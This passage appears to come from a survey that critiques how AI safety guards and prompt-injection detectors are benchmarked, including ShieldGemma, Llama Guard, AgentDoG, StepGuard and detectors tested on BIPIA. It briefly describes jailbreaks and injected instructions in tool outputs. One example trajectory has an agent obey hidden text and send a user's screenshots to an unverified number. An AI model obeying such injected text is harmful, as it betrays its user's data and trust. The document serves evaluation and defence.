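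ShieldGemma's recall of 1.7% on D2 may partly reflect correct answers to the question in its prompt. Majhi and colleagues gave it a policy about jailbreaks instead of its own policies on hate speech and other harms, and a plain question about bombs is harmful but arguably isn't a jailbreak. The same goes for ProtectAI's injection detector, which scored 0.004.

### Related models with and without training for the task

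Majhi and colleagues put the results for the six guards in an appendix. They considered "the fair comparison" to be with neural networks trained on the same data as the lightweight classifiers, so they fine-tuned two for the main results: DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, and Gemma 2 2B, a general model from Google. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

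ProtectAI built its injection detector from DeBERTa-v3-base too, so that pair shares a base model exactly. Google built ShieldGemma 2B from a Gemma 2 model of the same size, though not necessarily from the same version that Majhi and colleagues fine-tuned. The F1 scores of the two pairs are:

| Model | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned on the task | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
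| DeBERTa-v3, ProtectAI's detector | 0.721 | 0.004 | 0.695 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on the task | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.437 | 0.033 | 0.373 |

On D1, fine-tuning on the task adds 24 points for DeBERTa and 54 for Gemma. Differences in architecture can't explain the DeBERTa gap and are unlikely to explain much of the Gemma gap. A paper that presented the fine-tuned DeBERTa as a new method and ProtectAI's detector as the baseline would have reported a 24-point lead, even though the two are the same network with different training.

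The DeBERTa advantage disappears on D3, where the fine-tuned model scores 0.684 and ProtectAI's detector 0.695. Both are slightly below the 0.697 for flagging everything. The fine-tuned model, which had learned from cleanly spelled prompts, still caught 86.2% of the malicious prompts in D3, but it also flagged about three quarters of the harmless ones, so it barely told the two classes apart.

#### A word-counting classifier beats all six guards

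The SVM scores 0.964 on D1, which is 21 points above the best off-the-shelf guard. A logistic regression that uses only 100 words and word pairs scores 0.896. These results are weak evidence that counting words detects jailbreaks better than fine-tuning a language model with two or seven billion parameters, because the simple classifiers were trained on thousands of prompts from the same nine collections, while the guards were built for other data.

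On D2, where the test collections are new, the best SVM falls to 0.424. Granite Guardian scores 0.901 and WildGuard 0.899, both also well above the fine-tuned DeBERTa and Gemma. So the ranking depends on whether the test data resembles the new method's training data.

WildGuard caught 82.7% of the malicious prompts in D2, and the fine-tuned Gemma caught 66.5%. But WildGuard's precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts, while Gemma flagged about 21. Recall minus the false-positive rate is about 0.43 for WildGuard and 0.45 for Gemma, though neither figure is precise with only 100 harmless prompts. A different threshold might close most of the gap in recall, so these results don't quite establish that the guards are better on unfamiliar prompts.

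#### Different training data for the same test

Majhi and colleagues also report results for models trained on D1 and evaluated on the D2 test set. Gemma's score rises from 0.795 to 0.997, and DeBERTa's from 0.645 to 0.969. But D1 draws on all nine collections, including the five that D2 holds out, and 70% of its prompts are used for training. If both sets come from the same cleaned prompts, as the paper describes, then about 70% of the D2 test prompts are also in D1's training data, and the higher scores would mostly reflect the models having already seen those prompts.

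Mamba-130M may have had the same advantage. Majhi and colleagues use one trained version for all three test sets, and its training data included jailbreaks, so its score of 0.981 on D2 isn't reliable evidence that it generalizes to new sources.

LightGBM's results are similarly puzzling. It scored 0.948 on the disguised prompts of D3, 26 points above the fine-tuned Gemma, which is one of the paper's main findings. But in an appendix experiment, a LightGBM classifier apparently trained on D1 scored only 0.346 on D3, and it scored 0.991 on D2, compared with 0.412 in the main results. The most likely reason for the difference on D3 is that the classifier in the main results had trained on disguised prompts. If Gemma had trained only on clean prompts, the 26-point gap partly reflects a difference in training data, which the comparison was meant to avoid.

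Fine-tuning errors can also make a baseline look weak. With 16-bit floating point, a common number format, DeBERTa's calculations overflowed and its F1 collapsed, while a related format gave an F1 of 0.963 on D1. LoRA's default settings also attached no trainable matrices to DeBERTa and produced no error message. Majhi and colleagues found and fixed both problems, but they tried only one LoRA configuration and acknowledge that a wider search might improve the fine-tuned models.

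### Agent trajectories

In tests on agents, the question in the guard's template can differ from the one the test is scored on. *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren et al., 2026) trains guards to read an agent's whole trajectory and decide whether the agent did anything unsafe at any step. It tests them on ATBench, which has 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories of about nine turns each. A trajectory counts as safe if the agent refuses a malicious instruction.

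Llama Guard 4 caught 41 of the 250 unsafe trajectories (16.4% recall) and raised no false alarms. Its accuracy was 58.1% and its F1 was 28.2%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model not trained as a guard, flagged 498 of the 500 trajectories, including all 250 safe ones. It has no practical use as a detector, but its F1 was 66.3%, more than twice Llama Guard 4's.

Three models in the comparison descend from Llama 3.1 8B, and they behave very differently (the false-positive rates follow from the reported precision and recall):

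| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 99.2% | 100% | 66.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 12.7 |
| AgentDoG-Llama3.1-8B | 98.4% | about 23% | 88.8 |

So a Llama model of this size can do the task fairly well after training on trajectories. Meta's training for chat moderation had pushed Llama Guard 3 towards answering "safe", whereas Liu, Ren and colleagues trained AgentDoG to tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones. Their training also raised Qwen3-4B's F1 from 57.9 to 93.0, the highest in the comparison.

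The synthetic training data and the test data came from the same process. A language model planned a task around a chosen type of risk, and other components simulated the user, the agent and the tools. Liu, Ren and colleagues kept the tools in ATBench out of the training data, so the benchmark tests whether AgentDoG can handle unfamiliar tools. It is a weaker test of whether AgentDoG can handle trajectories written in unfamiliar ways, because the two sets may share patterns of phrasing and plot that the other guards had no chance to learn.

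#### What the prompts asked

Liu, Ren and colleagues used the official templates for most guards. This is usually good practice, but the templates for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard instruct the guard to judge only the last message, while ATBench counts an unsafe action anywhere in the trajectory. General models received AgentDoG's own prompt, which matches the task that the benchmark scores.

In one unsafe trajectory in the paper, a user asks an agent to find the most active member of a workplace group and congratulate that person. Hidden text in a tool's output tells the agent to forward data to a stranger, and a few steps later the agent sends screenshots to an unverified phone number. Its last action is to post congratulations to the wrong person. A guard that reads only the last message, as instructed, has little basis for flagging the trajectory.

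Liu, Ren and colleagues openly describe their task as fundamentally different from that of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. They attribute these guards' weak results partly to a lack of trajectories in training. They also say the guards "often overlook unsafe intermediate steps", which is true but a slightly unfair criticism of guards whose instructions exclude those steps.

PolyGuard, another guard for conversations, did much better than Llama Guard 3, with a recall of 87.6% and an F1 of 77.0. Its template lists the same 14 harm categories, but its question about the assistant's response doesn't restrict the verdict to the last message. The categories alone probably don't explain why Llama Guard 3 caught so little. Training may account for some of the difference, and so may PolyGuard's tendency to flag, since it flagged about 40% of the safe trajectories.

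ShieldGemma was at a greater disadvantage. It accepts only 8,192 tokens, so Liu, Ren and colleagues split each trajectory into pairs of a message from the user or a tool and the agent's reply, and based the verdict only on pairs that began with a user's message. Flagging an unsafe action that followed a tool's output therefore could not raise ShieldGemma's recall, although much of the risk in ATBench enters through tools. The recall of about 3% for its 9B and 27B versions mostly reflects this procedure and a content policy that doesn't fit the task, and is weak evidence of how well ShieldGemma would classify the excluded steps.

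#### Do general models beat guards?

Liu, Ren and colleagues conclude that general models significantly outperform existing guards on all three of their benchmarks, but their results don't support so broad a claim. On ATBench, PolyGuard scores 77.0, higher than Gemini 3 Flash (68.1) and four of the five open general models. On ASSE-Safety, a benchmark of agents that cause harm by mistake, the agent guard ShieldAgent scores 82.9, while the best general model scores 78.6.

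ATBench's labeling process also helped some of the general models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, QwQ and DeepSeek-V3.2 each labeled every trajectory. They agreed on 273 of the 500, and human reviewers checked a fifth of those and all of the other 227. The first three models were then tested in the comparison. On the 273 unanimous cases, a model that repeated its earlier label was automatically correct. GPT-5.2's F1 of 90.7 on ATBench is still impressive, but the guards had no comparable advantage.

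### The same guards on a revised benchmark

A later version of ATBench gives some idea of how much AgentDoG gained from the match between its training and test data. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) enlarged the benchmark to 1,000 trajectories, about half of them unsafe, and more than doubled the average trajectory length. In some trajectories, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. People checked every label.

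| Model | F1, first version | F1, revised | Accuracy, first version | Accuracy, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 93.0 | 71.1 | 92.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, its base model | 57.9 | 25.5 | 61.6 | 55.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 71.8 | 90.0 | 69.0 |

AgentDoG's F1 fell by 22 points. Its recall stayed fairly high, at 88.9%, but its false-positive rate rose from about 10% to about 60%. Flagging everything would give an F1 of about 66 on the revised set, only five points below AgentDoG's.

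AgentDoG's lead over its base model, Qwen3-4B, grew from 35 points to 46 in F1 but shrank from 31 points to 8 in accuracy. The metrics moved in opposite directions because Qwen3-4B had started to flag very little, which lowers F1 sharply, while AgentDoG had started to flag too much, which lowers F1 only slightly.

The drop doesn't prove that AgentDoG had learned the quirks of the first version, because most of the models in both comparisons lost accuracy on the revised trajectories. GPT-5.2 lost 21 points and AgentDoG lost 29. GPT-5.2 had also voted on the labels of the first version, so its drop is an imperfect measure of the added difficulty. Still, AgentDoG's accuracy lead over Llama Guard 4 shrank from 35 points to 6 when the same research group changed how it wrote the test. Another team, with its own agents and logs, should expect a lead closer to 6 points, or smaller.

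The successor models improved substantially with a small amount of relevant training. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes guards fine-tuned on roughly 1,000 selected examples, each with written reasoning from GPT-5.4. The smallest has 0.8 billion parameters, a fifteenth of Llama Guard 4's size. On R-Judge, an older benchmark of agent records, its F1 score is 74.6, compared with 63.2 for Llama Guard 4 and 20.1 for its own base model before fine-tuning.

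On the revised ATBench, the small model leads Llama Guard 4 by 21.5 points of F1 (63.2 against 41.7) but by only 2.2 points of accuracy (60.3% against 58.1%). Its F1 is higher largely because it flags more trajectories, with a recall of 68.6% against 30.9% for Llama Guard 4. Reporting only F1 would therefore make the small model seem to have learned much more about safety than its accuracy suggests.

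### A specialised guard outside its own task

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as AgentDoG, uses AgentDoG as a repurposed guard. The paper presents a guard trained to check an agent's next action before the agent carries it out. It compares this guard with general models, guards for conversations and guards for agents, on both complete trajectories and single actions.

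On complete trajectories, AgentDoG has an average F1 of 77.8, well above the 63.3 of its base model, Qwen3-4B. But on single actions, AgentDoG averages 61.1 and the base model 69.2. The gap in accuracy is wider, at 52.5% against 79.3%. Further training on complete trajectories seems to have made the model worse at the closely related task of classifying single actions.

AgentDoG's low scores come mostly from false alarms. One of the two benchmarks for single actions, TS-Bench-Dojo, consists of actions by agents that may have read injected instructions. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that AgentDoG caught nearly all of the unsafe actions but also flagged about 65% of the safe ones. Qwen3-4B caught about 61% of the unsafe actions and flagged about 3% of the safe ones. On the other benchmark, TS-Bench-Harm, AgentDoG flagged almost every action. A badly wrong threshold for this task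 explains these results better than an inability to recognise unsafe actions.

The prompts also differed. Zheng and colleagues prompted general models and StepGuard to judge the current action, but used the official prompts for specialised guards. AgentDoG's official prompt is to judge whether the agent took any unsafe action in the whole trajectory. If an earlier step was unsafe, or only looked suspicious, AgentDoG could follow its instructions and still answer "unsafe" when the current action was harmless. The experiment doesn't show how much of AgentDoG's deficit would remain if it were prompted to judge only the current action.

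Conversation guards did best where the test resembled the task they were built for. TS-Bench-Harm draws on AgentHarm, a collection of openly malicious requests to agents, such as to commit fraud. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 82.3 there, higher than StepGuard (75.2) and every other agent guard. On TS-Bench-Dojo, where the user's request is usually innocent and the danger comes from injected text, Llama Guard 3 scores 26.1 and StepGuard 93.0. Llama Guard 3's average across the two benchmarks, 54.2, is far from both of its scores.

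#### One guard, two scores

*AgentDoG* and *StepGuard* both include results for Llama Guard 3 8B on R-Judge, and both teams say they used the official template. *AgentDoG* reports an F1 of 56.7, and *StepGuard* reports 10.5. This 46-point difference, for the same guard on the same benchmark, is larger than most of the leads that papers report for new methods.

The scores most likely differ because the researchers converted agent records into conversations differently. Llama Guard's classification can change depending on how they divide the record into messages and whose message they put last. Neither score is necessarily wrong, but a new guard with an F1 of 60 would beat Llama Guard 3 by 3 points using one paper's score and by almost 50 using the other's.

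Some scores for existing guards also look odd. JoySafety and NemoGuard each have the same accuracy and F1, to one decimal place, on the first and revised versions of ATBench, although the revised version has twice as many trajectories and they are much longer. That would be a surprising coincidence even for one guard. Authors and reviewers probably check the baseline rows in a results table less carefully than the row for the new method.

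Zheng and colleagues made one choice that favours the baselines. For guards with a middle label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", they tried counting that label as safe and as unsafe, and reported the better result. Even so, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.0 on TS-Bench-Dojo.

### Where the new guard's lead comes from

These comparisons are useful as they stand for the deployment question. *AgentDoG*, for example, shows developers that Llama Guard 4 with its official template would miss most unsafe runs in logs that resemble ATBench.

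Answering the method question requires other experiments, and *StepGuard* contains several. Its main new training technique, Balance-GRPO, gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model currently judges less accurately. Adding this weighting to the same reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 81.5% to 82.2% and F1 from 81.9 to 82.1, and narrowed the accuracy gap between the two classes from 13 points to 8. On 100 hand-labelled agent records from NVIDIA, accuracy rose from 75% to 82%.

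These gains are much smaller than StepGuard's lead over AgentDoG, which is 9 points of accuracy on complete trajectories and 32 on single actions. Most of that lead must come from other sources, including StepGuard's training data, which contains single actions as well as complete trajectories, and its prompt, which matches the question on each benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how much StepGuard depends on training on each kind of risk. They trained one version on only two of ATBench's eight sources of risk, malicious user requests and instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. On the other six, its F1 was 78.1, compared with 35.6 for the base model and 80.7 for a version trained on all eight. Most of the gain therefore didn't require training examples of the risks being tested. The model seems to have learned something more general, perhaps simply ATBench's definition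 of an unsafe trajectory, which off-the-shelf guards are not trained on.

The clearest case is TS-Bench-Harm, where Llama Guard 3 had beaten StepGuard by 7 points. Zheng and colleagues suspected that StepGuard had been trained on too few openly malicious requests, so they added 1,000 examples from the training data of ProGuard, a guard for harmful content. StepGuard's method stayed the same, but its F1 rose by 7.8 points to 83.0, just ahead of Llama Guard 3. The researchers did not give Llama Guard 3 similar training for the injected instructions in TS-Bench-Dojo, so nobody knows how far 1,000 examples would have raised its score of 26.1.

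## Benchmarks that test existing guards outside their original task

Some studies test existing guards without proposing a new one, so their authors have less reason to favour any system. But the tests can still involve unfamiliar harms and formats, and unequal prompts. Two of these studies reach opposite conclusions about the same guard.

### Guards and general models on the same items

In Safety-Flag, Hu tested four guards and six general models on the same items, so differences between their scores can't come from different test data. The general models all received the same multiple-choice prompt, with option A to flag the content and option B to leave it. Each guard used the prompt template, policy slot and output format that its developers specify.

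Hu left one of Safety-Flag's seven benchmarks, Ethics, out of the guard comparison. It asks whether everyday actions are morally wrong, which is not what content-safety guards are for. The table shows averages over the other six, with three of the general models listed separately:

| System | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
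| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General models, mean of six | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 9% |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but that average is a poor reference point because Llama 3.1 8B pulls it up a lot. Without Llama, the average would be about 23%. Some of Llama's false alarms come from the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters of the two options, Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%.

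ShieldGemma's narrow policy probably explains many of its misses, but OLMo 2 7B, a general model with no such policy, missed just as many harmful items. A high miss rate doesn't prove there is a gap in the taxonomy, because it can also come from a strong tendency to answer "safe".

WildGuard has the lowest average of the two error rates, at 12.0%, compared with 14.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, the best general model. However, WildGuard's training data overlaps with one of the six benchmarks, which is also called WildGuard. Aegis's training data also overlaps with the benchmark that shares its name, and Hu reports the overlapping results separately. If WildGuard made no errors on the benchmark that shares its name, its average error on the other five would be 14.4%, compared with 14.1% for Qwen2.5-32B. The overlap could therefore account for WildGuard's whole lead over the general model.

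The labels are also less certain on some benchmarks than on others. Hu had two language models relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Across all six, the two models' kappas with the benchmark labels were 0.89 and 0.87. On Aegis they were 0.68 and 0.61, although the kappa between the two models was 0.91. A guard trained on Aegis data may do well on that benchmark partly because it learned the same disputed labels.

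### Harm rates and the choice of guard

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard swap places depending on how common harmful items are. If a miss costs the same as a false alarm ($\lambda = 1$), Hu's cost formula, $R = (1-p)f + p\lambda m$, gives these results:

| Harmful share | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.051 | 0.131 | 0.010 |
| 26% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| 50% | 0.197 | 0.120 | 0.500 |

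WildGuard is clearly better than Llama Guard 3 on a balanced benchmark, but clearly worse when 1% of items are harmful. They perform equally well when about 26% of items are harmful.

The last column shows that treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad is a strange assumption when harm is rare. With 1% harmful items, the best choice would be to run no guard at all. Llama Guard 3 becomes worth running once a miss is about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, and WildGuard overtakes it at about 35 times. Researchers who pick "the best guard" from a balanced benchmark may therefore choose the wrong baseline for a product in which nearly everything is harmless.

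### ShieldGemma's conflicting results

ShieldGemma flagged very little in Safety-Flag, and it caught only about 3% of unsafe trajectories in *AgentDoG*, mostly because of how the researchers ran it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern, with high recall and low precision.

TRACE tests 18 guards on the output of reasoning models, including their reasoning traces. Wu and colleagues gave 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to four reasoning models, including two chosen because they had been edited to suppress refusals. This produced 5,000 complete sets of prompt, reasoning trace and final response. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote, and their labels agreed with human labels for 1,000 sets at a kappa of 0.84.

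About 57% of the prompts, 46% of the traces and 45% of the responses are unsafe. With those shares, both sizes of ShieldGemma have a lower F1 than a detector that flags everything:

| System | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 50.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| Flag everything | 72.6 | 63.0 | 62.1 |

Wu and colleagues report that ShieldGemma's false-positive rate was much higher than its miss rate. If that holds for the 9B model on prompts, where its F1 was 60.5, its false-positive rate must have been at least 43%. In Safety-Flag, its false-positive rate was 3.8%.

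A lower threshold would raise both recall and the false-positive rate, but it can't explain the clash by itself. In Safety-Flag, ShieldGemma caught 49.8% of the harmful items. Randomly flagging 41% of the items it had not flagged would raise its false-positive rate to 43% and its recall to about 70%. In TRACE, ShieldGemma had the same 43% false-positive rate, but its F1 of 60.5 implies a recall of only 57%. ShieldGemma was therefore worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in TRACE, whatever threshold Wu and colleagues used.

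Harder test items could explain the lower recall. TRACE includes encoded prompts, jailbreaks, and harms such as reckless financial advice, which ShieldGemma's four harm types don't obviously cover. But harder items don't explain the false alarms, because the safe prompts are real conversations from WildChat, which have no obvious reason to set off a guard more than ten times as often. Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4 missed unsafe items in TRACE more often than they flagged safe ones, so the data didn't make every guard flag too much. The Chinese text doesn't explain the false alarms either, since ShieldGemma 9B scored 59.4 on the English prompts alone.

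The most likely cause is the way Wu and colleagues prompted ShieldGemma or converted its output. Hu used the probabilities of ShieldGemma's "yes" and "no" tokens. Wu and colleagues report general settings for all the guards, such as a limit of 1,024 output tokens, but not ShieldGemma's prompt, policy or threshold. Running its four policies separately and flagging any item that violated at least one would not fully explain the result, because even if each policy had a false-positive rate of 3.8%, the combined rate could not exceed about 15%.

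Results for encoded prompts also point to the set-up. On a subset of requests disguised with ciphers or similar encodings, the 2B and 9B models have identical F1 scores in all nine columns. Two models of different sizes are unlikely to match this exactly unless they gave almost every item the same verdict, presumably "unsafe". Either ShieldGemma answers "yes" to text it can't decode, or the evaluation counted unclear replies as unsafe. Running Hu's procedure on TRACE's safe prompts would probably settle the question.

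Until then, ShieldGemma's TRACE score is a bad reference point for a new guard. YuFeng-XGuard 8B, the best guard on reasoning traces, scores 84.3, which is 25 points above ShieldGemma 9B but only 21 points above flagging everything.

#### Are reasoning traces harder to classify?

The 18 guards averaged an F1 of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on responses and 66.3 on reasoning traces. Wu and colleagues conclude that traces are the hardest to classify. Some of the drop from prompts to traces occurs because a smaller share of the traces is unsafe.

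This effect is small for a good guard. PolyGuard 8B scored 91.2 on prompts, and with the same error rates it would score about 90 if only 46% of the items were unsafe. It scored 82.6 on traces, so most of the drop comes from higher error rates. The average score is also four points lower on traces than on responses, even though the two have almost the same class balance. The conclusion seems right, but most of these guards weren't trained on reasoning traces, so the result doesn't show how hard traces would be for guards that were.

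Octopus had an advantage on TRACE because it was trained on prompts and responses from S-Eval, the collection that also supplied TRACE's unsafe prompts. Its F1 on traces is 80.1, the third highest, and some of that score may come from this overlap.

### Professional tasks and the policy text

Different policy texts can make a comparison between two guards hard to interpret. Zhou, Jangam and colleagues (2026), in *SafePro*, wrote 275 harmful tasks for AI agents doing professional work. They made 195 by adding a harmful instruction to an ordinary task from GDPval, a benchmark of such work, and wrote the other 80 from scratch. In one task, the agent is told to write a report on a child's development for a school social worker, and to leave out the child's kicking and screaming so that earlier work with the child looks effective.

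These requests look quite different from the ones chat guards usually see. On average, they are more than eight times as long as AgentHarm tasks, and much of the text can be harmless. Qwen3Guard 8B detected 10.9% of them, and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B detected 50.5%.

Zhou and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy they had written, with nine principles that match the benchmark's risk categories, including financial harm, misinformation and discrimination, while Qwen3Guard used its own predefined policy. The 40-point gap therefore combines the effect of the policy with differences in size, training and reasoning. The result is still useful to a developer choosing between the two guards as shipped, because gpt-oss-safeguard lets developers supply their own policy.

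Results for three general models give a rough idea of what the policy text contributes. Zhou and colleagues asked them whether each task had a clear unsafe intent, first without the nine principles and then with them:

| Model | Recall without principles | Recall with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0% | 91.6% |

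The principles added 18 points for Gemini, 7 for GPT-5-mini and nothing for Claude. They might matter more for a guard, because its own policy can direct it away from these harms. Running gpt-oss-safeguard with Qwen3Guard's categories would have shown how much of the gap comes from the policy, but Zhou and colleagues didn't run that test.

gpt-oss-safeguard had almost the same nine principles as the general models, so a missing category can't explain why it still trailed them by about 40 points. It is probably much smaller than the three models it trailed, and it also had less favourable conditions. The general models' prompt named the occupation the agent was acting in, and Zhou and colleagues had adjusted its version without principles until every model wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the original, harmless tasks.

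The guards were tested only on harmful tasks, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show whether gpt-oss-safeguard, which scored 50.5%, raises few false alarms or many. For the general models, the reported F1 scores imply that at least 97% of the tasks they flagged using the nine principles were harmful.

Detection also varied by sector. Qwen3Guard caught none of the 31 manufacturing tasks and about a quarter of the 31 retail tasks, while gpt-oss-safeguard's detection rate ranged from 30% in government to 83% in information. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the guards lack knowledge of particular professions. The sectors may also contain different kinds of harm, and some of the variation is probably chance because each sector has only 22 to 43 tasks.

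### Misinformation in eight languages

Misinformation gives a clearer example of harms that fit no category. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions and turned them into 440 requests to write an article. They replaced names and places with others from around the world and translated everything into eight languages. The resulting dataset, GlobalLies, gave them 669,280 prompts for three generations of Llama Guard. The share that each model flagged as unsafe was:

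| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Khan and colleagues attribute most of the jump in the last column to the defamation category that Meta added to Llama Guard 3. That is plausible because many of the prompts make false claims about named people, but Meta also changed the base model and the training data between generations. Running Llama Guard 3 without the defamation category in its prompt would test this explanation better.

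Many of the prompts still fit none of Llama Guard's categories. Khan and colleagues cite a request for an article about how full-time jobs were falling throughout the Biden administration. The request defames nobody and isn't clearly about elections. A guard would also need economic data to know that the claim was false. Answering "safe" is correct under Llama Guard's policy, but Khan and colleagues treat every prompt in the dataset as unsafe.

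That expectation is doubtful for some of the prompts. One template asks for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in a country, and the researchers fill in the country at random. The original claim was false, but it might be true of another country. The dataset's size is also a little misleading, because the prompts are variations on 440 templates, and a guard that misses one version will probably miss many others.

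The differences between languages are more informative about the guard itself. The requests are the same in every language, so a gap in the taxonomy would affect all languages equally. Llama Guard 3 flags less than a quarter as many prompts in Igbo as in English, which suggests that it handles Igbo poorly. The higher rate in Urdu is harder to interpret because GlobalLies has no harmless prompts. The guard may be better at recognising misinformation in Urdu, or it may just flag more Urdu text of any kind.

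However, low recall doesn't always mean that a guard was built for a different task. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* uses four datasets filtered for content harms such as violence, hate speech and self-harm, most of which chat guards are supposed to catch. Qwen3Guard 4B had a recall of 84%, but larger models, including the 12B Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, missed up to 75% of the unsafe content. A guard that misses this much on a task close to its original one would probably do badly on a new task too, even if its taxonomy covered every harm.

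### Tool use

Guards built for chat may not be able to interpret an agent's tool calls. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models and 7 guards on more than 1,000 records of agents using tools. Its 12 risk categories cover security threats, such as prompt injection and privacy leaks, and operational failures, such as made-up information or mismatches with a tool's interface.

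Scores on TraceSafe correlated strongly ($\rho = 0.79$) with scores on benchmarks for handling structured data such as JSON, but had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks. Good results on chat benchmarks are therefore a weak reason to expect a guard to do well on tool calls, or to choose it as a baseline for them.

The correlation doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that skill with structured data drives performance. General models consistently beat the guards on TraceSafe, and they are probably better at handling JSON too. Mixing the two groups could produce a strong correlation even if JSON skill made no difference within either group. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.91 if the calculation included all 20 systems.

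The operational failures also complicate the comparison. A tool call with an invented argument may be useless but not harmful under any chat guard's policy, yet the benchmark marks a guard wrong for calling it "safe". General models can follow any definition of risk given in the prompt. Part of their lead may come from that flexibility, which matters for deployment but has little to do with reading JSON.

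Accuracy didn't fall as the number of steps in a record grew, and detection improved in the later stages. Most models did worse on the longer trajectories of the revised ATBench, but the cause there may be something other than length, such as risks that take effect several turns later.

Llama Guard's recall also changes a great deal from one set of trajectories to another. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) introduces two versions of ATBench for particular agent systems. It uses guards' native templates where they exist. The recall figures, alongside those from the first ATBench, are:

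| Test set | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench, first version | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| ATBench-Codex | 10.4% | 34.0% |
| ATBench-Claw | 40.2% | 60.0% |

The share of unsafe trajectories that Llama Guard 4 caught was nearly four times as large on ATBench-Claw as on the first ATBench. Its false-positive rate on ATBench-Claw works out to about 5%, so it didn't reach the higher share by flagging everything. A paper that tested it on just one of these sets could describe it as nearly useless or fairly good, depending on the set.

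#### Judging function calls

Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tests a different kind of model on tool use. It evaluates FlowJudge and GLIDER, two small language models fine-tuned to grade text against a written rubric. The data came from HammerBench, which contains conversations, lists of available tools and the function calls an agent chose. The models had to decide whether each of 13,054 calls was relevant, used a listed tool and had enough parameters.

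FlowJudge had an F1 of 0.09 and GLIDER had 0.38. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised FlowJudge's F1 to 0.50. GLIDER, given the same prompt, graded the examples instead of the real function call, so it produced no usable result.

FlowJudge's scores were also inconsistent, with a kappa of only about 0.26 between three runs that used the same prompt and default settings. It gave one correct call the full score of 2 once and a score of 1 twice. In one of the explanations, it judged that all three criteria were met but still marked the call down for missing details. Mozilla.ai points out that neither developer had trained a judge for function calls, but contradictions like this would be a problem on any task.

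### Injection detectors on emails and tables

Mozilla.ai also ran ten prompt injection detectors on attacks hidden in emails and tables. The 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables came from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in realistic documents. BIPIA contains only attacks, so Mozilla.ai added 11,248 harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, WildGuard's dataset, and used the same ones in both tests.

A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67 on the emails and 0.80 on the tables. The table below shows five of the ten detectors, with false-positive rates worked out from the reported precision and recall:

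| Detector | F1, emails | F1, tables | Recall, emails | Recall, tables | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.86 | 0.91 | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Deepset | 0.78 | 0.87 | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| Sentinel | 0.87 | 0.03 | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| Harm Guard | 0.63 | 0.17 | 46% | 9% | about 1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

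Deepset's F1 of 0.87 on tables is only 0.07 higher than a detector would get by flagging every prompt, and Deepset flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Mozilla.ai recommends PIGuard, the only detector that did well on both sets, and describes it as permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. But PIGuard flagged about a quarter of them, which would be far too many for most products.

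Sentinel had the highest F1 on emails and nearly the lowest on tables. Its false-positive rate was low in both tests, so its low F1 on tables came from missed attacks. Someone who had tested only emails would have chosen it as the strongest baseline.

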